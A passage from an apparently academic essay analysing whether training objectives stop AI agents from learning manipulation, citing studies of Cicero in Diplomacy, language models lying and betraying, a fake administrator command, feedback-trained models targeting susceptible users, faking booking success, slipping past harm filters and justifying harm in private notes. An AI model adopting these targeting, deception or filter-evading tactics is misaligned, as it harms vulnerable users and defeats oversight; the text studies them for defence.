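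The detector also looked for only a narrow kind of deception. It compared each turn's orders with moves promised in one message or agreed to in reply to the previous one. It could miss agreements to form an alliance and deceptions that developed over a long conversation. It probably would not have counted Cicero's offer to defend England or its story about a girlfriend. But it did count people who honestly changed their minds and forgot to say so.

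The persuasion result is firmer, with a precision of 0.81, but it doesn't measure manipulation, because good advice also counts as persuasion. People may also have resisted Cicero's suggestions because they had recognized it as an AI agent, which they could do fairly well by the end of a game. Cicero also had little need to persuade anyone. It won 20 of the 24 games, and in 180 further games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, a difference that could easily be chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

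### The penalty or the message training?

Cicero's design suggests that its low rate of broken commitments is not evidence that human regularization prevents manipulation. The KL penalty applies to Cicero's moves. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning to train its messages, so its language model was never rewarded for a lie that won points. Liu and colleagues' buyer, by contrast, was rewarded for whatever words lowered the price.

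The penalty does give Cicero some incentive to keep promises. Its imitation policy takes the conversation as input, so after Cicero promises a move, the policy assigns that move a higher probability and the penalty for other moves rises. But if people break such promises 2% of the time, the penalty for breaking one is only 0.012 of a full win. Capturing a single centre from a trusting neighbour can be worth five times as much.

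Bakhtin and colleagues directly tested the effect of tying messages to plans by asking experts to judge unfiltered messages in 126 situations. A language model that knew the state of the game wrote messages consistent with the agent's plan 83.3% of the time, and 92.9% of the time when it also received the planned moves. No similar comparison isolates the effect of the penalty, because Wongkamjan and colleagues' games with people did not include a version of Cicero without it.

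The goal of scoring points still influenced Cicero's messages in two ways. Cicero asked people for the moves that suited it best among those they might accept, and it discarded messages that would hurt its own position. Bakhtin and colleagues note that it did not consider how a conversation would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. It therefore could not build trust over several turns to prepare a betrayal. An agent that planned this far ahead would have more to gain from deception, and a penalty on its moves would do little to prevent that deception.

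### Language models that play without special training

Later evidence comes from general-purpose language models, which can now play Diplomacy from written instructions. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) found that such models make promises, scheme and betray other players without special training for the game. It also compared how reliable and how aggressive four of the models were, and found that some changed their behaviour sharply against stronger opponents.

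In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues told a model playing Turkey to win over six hostile neighbours, all played by a small model called Mistral-Small. They assigned it one of six methods and ran 20 trials of each. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake administrator message ordering the recipient to obey succeeded about as often as the best of the other methods and shifted allegiances more than twice as far.

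A person would probably dismiss the fake command, so it resembles a partner-specific exploit, while the lies might work on people too. An anchor fitted to human games would give the fake command a tiny probability and the lies a substantial one. A moderate KL penalty could therefore remove the fake command, which was the more powerful tactic in this experiment, and leave the lies, which are the tactic that puts people at risk.

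Studies of other games have counted how often language models break their promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the models did something other than what they had publicly announced 56.6% of the time on average. But a broken promise isn't always harmful. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes a game in which players choose between a cheap and an expensive option. Five copies of a Llama model announced the expensive option and then nearly always chose the cheap one, earning 3 points each, while GPT agents all chose the expensive option and earned 2 each. Counting broken promises therefore doesn't measure how much the other players lost.

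## Whether realistic or varied partners prevent manipulation

A penalty for departing from human behaviour still lets an agent use manipulative tactics that people use. A varied population of training partners includes some who see through a trick, and a realistic simulator responds to a trick as real people do. Both changes can remove exploits that work only on particular partners, but neither necessarily removes a tactic that works on real people.

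### When a tactic works on only a few partners

The argument for variety is about averages. An agent trained with many partners maximizes its average reward, so a trick that works on a few and annoys the rest should lower its score. Suppose a tactic gains the agent 5 points with the 2% of partners who are susceptible to it and loses 1 point with everyone else. If the agent uses it on everyone, its average reward changes by

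0.02 × 5 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.88,

and training removes the tactic.

Now suppose the agent can choose its targets. It recognizes 90% of susceptible partners and mistakes 1% of the others for susceptible ones. The change becomes

0.02 × 0.90 × 5 − 0.98 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.08,

and training keeps the tactic.

More generally, let *s* be the share of susceptible partners. If the agent uses the tactic on a fraction *t* of them and a fraction *f* of the others, its average reward changes by 5*st* − (1 − *s*)*f*. This is positive when

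*t*/*f* > (1 − *s*)/(5*s*).

If 2% of partners are susceptible, the agent has to be at least 9.8 times as likely to use the tactic on a susceptible partner as on anyone else.

| How well the agent recognizes susceptible partners | Susceptible partners targeted | Others targeted | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 100% | −0.88 |
| Poorly | 60% | 20% | −0.14 |
| Moderately | 50% | 5% | 0.00 |
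| Well | 90% | 1% | +0.08 |
| Perfectly | 100% | 0% | +0.10 |

Adding resistant partners makes the test stricter. If only 0.2% of partners were susceptible, the required ratio would be about 100, and the agent that recognizes them well would lose slightly by using the tactic. But an agent with perfect recognition would still gain something, however rare susceptible partners were. Variety also gives the agent a reason to learn to recognize susceptible partners, just as a fictitious co-play agent learns to work out what kind of partner it has.

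### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training finds such targets. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and trained it to earn high ratings from users simulated by a language model. In each round, the model talked with these users, and training then made its replies in the best-rated conversations more likely and those in the worst-rated ones less likely. The next round used the updated model.

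The four tasks each gave the model a reason to behave badly.

| Task | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as using drugs | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking a trip | Good news, although the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
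| Advice on trying something harmful | Whatever led to a pleasant first experience | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

When every user gave ratings of this kind, the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

Most people who talk about their problems would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves, so Williams and colleagues mixed susceptible and resistant users in the therapy-style task. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. The background text described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model still targeted the susceptible users when the text didn't call them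 gullible.

No real users took part. The researchers decided what the susceptible users would reward and gave the two groups different backgrounds, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward such replies or how easily a model could identify them. It does show that a model can learn to find and exploit a small group through ordinary training on ratings, if the group exists and the conversation reveals who belongs to it.

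This behaviour is also easy to miss. In the invented example with good recognition, the agent uses its tactic in fewer than 3% of all conversations. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users and found no difference from the original model.

The first of two remedies mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little in the therapy-style task, although the model did better on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

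In the second remedy, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one that used a five-point harm scale and one that trained the model against the rejected replies. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy-style and political tasks, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that passed. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder for users to notice because they don't later discover that a booking is missing.

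Companies also train on ratings from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to earn the "Love" reactions that people can give to replies from Meta's chatbot. The training also includes rewards for helpfulness and safety. These could counteract harmful replies that users love, but only those that the helpfulness and safety models detect.

### When the agent cannot tell users apart

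In this calculation, an agent that can't recognize susceptible users drops the tactic if few users reward it and uses it on everyone if enough do. If the tactic gains 5 with a susceptible user and loses 1 with any other, using it on everyone becomes the better choice once susceptible users make up more than a sixth of the population.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* with a chatbot trained to comfort people. A simulated user described a personal problem, and the reward was the user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. In the standard set of 500 user profiles, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The chatbot couldn't see what a user wanted, and the opening message gave little indication. The researchers changed the share of such users to 0%, 12% or 50% and kept everything else the same.

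They then tested the chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and other members vote. Of the posters the forum had judged at fault, the model told 34% before training that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure almost unchanged. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seeking users raised it by 3 to 4 points.

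False reassurance rose by 11 points even when posters at fault asked the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong, compared with 13 points when they made no such request. The chatbot also reassured blameless posters more often, so it had become more willing to reassure everyone rather than worse at telling who was at fault.

When the chatbot was told each user's goal during training, it instead learned to tailor its reassurance to what the user wanted. It reassured at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Among other posters, it reassured those at fault less often than the original model did. Neither trained version matched its reassurance to the facts better than the original model did.

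Reassurance isn't always manipulation, since some of these people want comfort more than a verdict. But telling someone who asked for the truth that they did nothing wrong can mislead them about a conflict they still have to resolve. The result also shows a limit of variety, since the chatbot learned to give validation even though three quarters of the users in the standard mix did not want it. Zhang and colleagues explain that the chatbot rarely tried challenging anyone during training, so it seldom learned that some users would have preferred it. In terms of the calculation, the loss with other users was too small to outweigh the gain.

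Zhang and colleagues tested one main model on single replies to simulated users. Five of six published models trained for empathy also gave more false reassurance than their original versions to people who asked for honesty, but these models differed from the originals in other ways too.

### How easily an agent could recognize susceptible people

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 language models would take advantage of the vulnerabilities people often reveal in conversation. Each model acted as a company's assistant and advised a simulated customer on a choice between two options. They first found which option the model recommended by itself, then secretly instructed it to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The assistant had always recommended the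 refund, but once told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

To separate exploitation from ordinary sales talk, Jiang and colleagues paired each message revealing a vulnerability with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". They measured how much more often the secret goal led a model to use the customer's situation as leverage when that situation was a vulnerability than when it was not. Across nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 points for distress. Twelve of the 15 models exploited at least one of these vulnerabilities.

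The models were following an instruction, not a strategy learned from reward, so the study doesn't show that training would produce the same behaviour. It does suggest that a model can notice and use a disclosed vulnerability without special training. Two models were encouraging exceptions. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, promoted the secret goal in no more than 2.1% of its replies. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it fairly often but was less likely to exploit a customer's finances when money was tight.

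An agent may also learn from what people do. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues analysed how people's choices changed when an agent controlled their rewards to steer them. Patterns in a person's ordinary choices predicted their susceptibility to steering (*r* = −0.60), and 36% of people resisted. George and colleagues propose using such measurements to protect people at risk, but an agent with access to them could use them to select targets.

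### Realistic models as practice for manipulation

An agent doesn't need to target particular people if most people share a weakness, and a realistic model of people helps it find that weakness. Dezfouli and colleagues showed this by training agents on models of people's choices in the two tasks described earlier and a third in which people pressed a key.

| Task | People used to fit the model | New people tested | Result |
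|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 484 | 157 | Chose the agent's target 70% of the time, against 50% expected without steering |
| Pressing a key for one signal but not for another | 770 | 139 | Made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing money with the agent | 232 | 209 with a selfish agent, 155 with a fair one | The selfish agent earned more; the fair one left a smaller gap in earnings |

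Of the three tasks, only the key-pressing one shows that an agent can manipulate people without knowing anything about them as individuals. People saw 350 signals and had to press the space bar for 90% of them and hold back for the rest. The agent could choose only the order of the signals, and it received no information about how the person was doing. It placed more of the rare signals towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, and errors rose by a modest 23%.

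In the choice between squares, by contrast, the agent adjusted to each person. In simulations, it detected when a player tended to switch back to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward. It then placed the other square's rewards on the turns when the player was about to switch back, so the player never saw them. This strategy depends on an accurate model of how people react. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that a model can become unreliable when an agent pushes people into situations missing from the original data. That could protect people somewhat, and a more realistic model would remove the protection.

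However, the model doesn't have to be very accurate. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied people who made decisions with the help of an AI recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each piece of information had supported it. In one task, people judged whether a defendant would reoffend, and the scores covered details such as age and criminal record.

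Li and Yin proceeded in three steps:

1. They recorded the decisions of 272 people across four tasks and trained a small network to predict a decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were correct 65% to 79% of the time.
2. They chose a decision that they wanted people to make. In the adversarial experiment, this depended on a characteristic such as race or sex. The target for Black defendants was "will reoffend", and for white defendants it was "will not reoffend".
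3. They adjusted the explanation's scores until the network predicted that decision. The total still had to support the AI's original recommendation, so the explanation didn't obviously contradict it.

The researchers showed the altered explanations to 310 new people and compared them with 603 others who saw explanations from two standard methods. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in each of two error rates. People who saw the altered explanations made significantly less fair decisions by the first measure in the income and reoffending tasks (p < .05), and by the second in a task about detecting bias in text (p < .01). The effect was only marginal in the fourth task, detecting toxic text (p < .1). The bias-detection result was significant even though it came from the least accurate of the four models of people.

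People didn't seem to notice, and rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. When Li and Yin used the same method to steer people towards probably correct decisions, accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. The model of people was equally useful for both purposes, and the results differed because the researchers chose different targets.

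A defender of realism could reply that these models leave out much of how people respond to manipulation. Real customers discover a false booking, complain and go elsewhere. If the simulator included these reactions and the reward counted them, some lies would stop paying off. This is a good argument for also simulating what happens after a conversation. But doing so helps only with tactics that people eventually discover, and a longer relationship also gives an agent time to build trust before abusing it, as Dezfouli and colleagues' selfish agent did.

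### Training for the worst case

Better partners leave the agent's objective unchanged, so several proposals change the objective instead. One is to replace the average over partners with the worst result:

maximize over π the minimum over *k* of *J*(π, π<sub>*k*</sub>),

where *J* is again the average reward. A small group then counts as much as a large one.

Whether this helps depends on who the worst-case partners are. Suppose honest behaviour earns the agent 10 points with every partner, and the tactic gains 5 points with susceptible partners but loses 1 with the others. If the agent uses the tactic on everyone, its worst result falls to 9. With the good recognition described above, the worst result is 9.99, so honesty still scores slightly higher. With perfect recognition, the worst result is 10 either way, so the objective scores honesty and manipulation equally.

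The result reverses if the susceptible users are the ones who dislike honesty. In the next table, 2% of users want validation, and the gain and loss from flattery are again 5 and 1.

| Agent's behaviour | Rating from validation seekers | Rating from others | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 4 | 10 | 9.88 | 4 |
| Flatters everyone | 9 | 9 | 9.00 | 9 |
| Flatters only validation seekers | 9 | 10 | 9.98 | 9 |

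If the agent can't tell users apart, training on average reward keeps it honest, while training on worst-case reward makes it flatter everyone to get more reward from the 2%. Worst-case training would protect people only if the worst case were defined by how well users fared instead of how much reward they gave.

The evidence from human-AI coordination doesn't settle whether training with realistic or varied partners prevents manipulation. MEP, a population method that trains an agent more with difficult partners, produced some of the better agents for playing Overcooked with people, but players in that game share a score, so an agent can't gain at a person's expense.

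### Counting the partner's outcome

Another change is to reward the agent for how well its partner does. Dezfouli and colleagues' fair agent is the best evidence that this works with people. Its only reward was a penalty in the last round, proportional to the gap between its total earnings and the investor's. People invested more with it as the game went on.

However, equality alone is an incomplete goal. If the investor puts in *x* of the round's 20 units and the agent repays *y*, the investor ends with 20 − *x* + *y*. The agent receives triple the investment, so it ends with 3*x* − *y*. If the investor puts in 5 units and gets nothing back, both end with 15. If the investor puts in all 20 and gets 30 back, both end with 30. The fair agent gets the same reward in both cases, although in the first the investor would have been better off keeping all 20 units.

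Rewarding the total has the opposite weakness. The total is 20 + 2*x* however the players divide it, so the agent would encourage large investments but have no reason to repay them. A weighted sum helps only if the partner's weight is high enough. In the invented sale, the false deadline still increases the agent's reward at any weight below 1.

These calculations assume that someone knows how the partner fared. A negotiation game records the partner's points, but in a conversation developers often have only the user's rating. Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit such ratings. Although its entire reward came from users' satisfaction, it encouraged some of them to harm themselves. Ratings collected weeks later might be closer to people's interests, since a user could by then regret having followed the advice, but a user who never discovered the deception would still give a good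 rating.

### Penalizing changes in what people want

An agent can also raise its reward by changing its users, for example by making them want whatever it can easily supply. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed in 2022 that developers estimate how a recommender system would change people's preferences and penalize the changes. Such an objective has the form

*R* − β*D*(*p*, *p*<sub>0</sub>),

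where *p* describes what a person wants after using the system, *p*<sub>0</sub> is what they would otherwise have wanted, *D* measures the difference and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The main difficulty is again choosing the baseline, here *p*<sub>0</sub>. People's tastes change even without an AI system, and a strong penalty would discourage teaching as well as manipulation. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal of this kind would be enough without unrealistic assumptions.

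The penalty would also miss most of the behaviour in their experiment. Users in the therapy-style task already had a harmful desire, and the model encouraged it. In the booking task, the model's lie changed what users believed about their trip but not their wish to travel. A false deadline works the same way on a buyer who already wants the product. The advice task fits the penalty better, because users hadn't decided whether to try something harmful and the model influenced their decision.

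### Checking for honesty

The most direct remedy is to look for deception and penalize it. This works best on claims that someone can verify, such as whether a booking exists. But true statements can also mislead. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a computer-game character designed to deceive players. The character relied on misdirection instead of fabrication in 95.8% of cases, mostly using true statements and selective framing that a fact-checker would pass.

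A check therefore has to judge how a statement is used, which is difficult for current models. Jiang and colleagues tested whether detectors could separate sales talk that exploits a customer's situation from sales talk that doesn't. Language models given only instructions averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained on labelled examples reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when also given the customer's message.

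The detectors did worse at protecting vulnerable customers, who need it most. With the open models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to these customers, compared with 8% to 16% of similar replies to the matched customers. Sympathetic and exploitative replies both mention the person's troubles, which may explain the difference. Accuracy also fell for kinds of vulnerability absent from the training examples.

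Using such a detector in training creates another problem, because training then rewards the agent for manipulation that the detector misses. Williams and colleagues' booking model found manipulation of this kind when it switched from lying to discouragement. Zhang and colleagues penalized false reassurance directly, with inconsistent results. One version of the penalty eliminated false reassurance in one training run, reduced it in another and had no effect in a third.

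Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before replying. In these notes, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when the researchers had made that hard to argue, so someone looking for an admission of bad intent would rarely have found one.

Removing obviously manipulative tactics might also reduce an agent's influence on people less than expected. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compared models steered towards manipulation with models that were not. On public policy, both influenced people more than written information on cards did, and the difference between them was not significant. On financial questions, the steered model was better at strengthening beliefs people already held, but not at reversing beliefs or getting people to commit money. Counting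 manipulative phrases may therefore be a poor measure of how much an agent changes people's decisions, and it can't show whether the change is good for them.

Developers can at least design tests that expose targeting. Jiang and colleagues use paired messages to check whether an assistant treats people differently when they are short of money, which an average over all customers would hide. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for people who are and aren't at fault, and including some people who ask for honesty in the tests. Both tests depend on the developer knowing which differences between people to look for, but an agent in training can exploit any difference that affects its reward.
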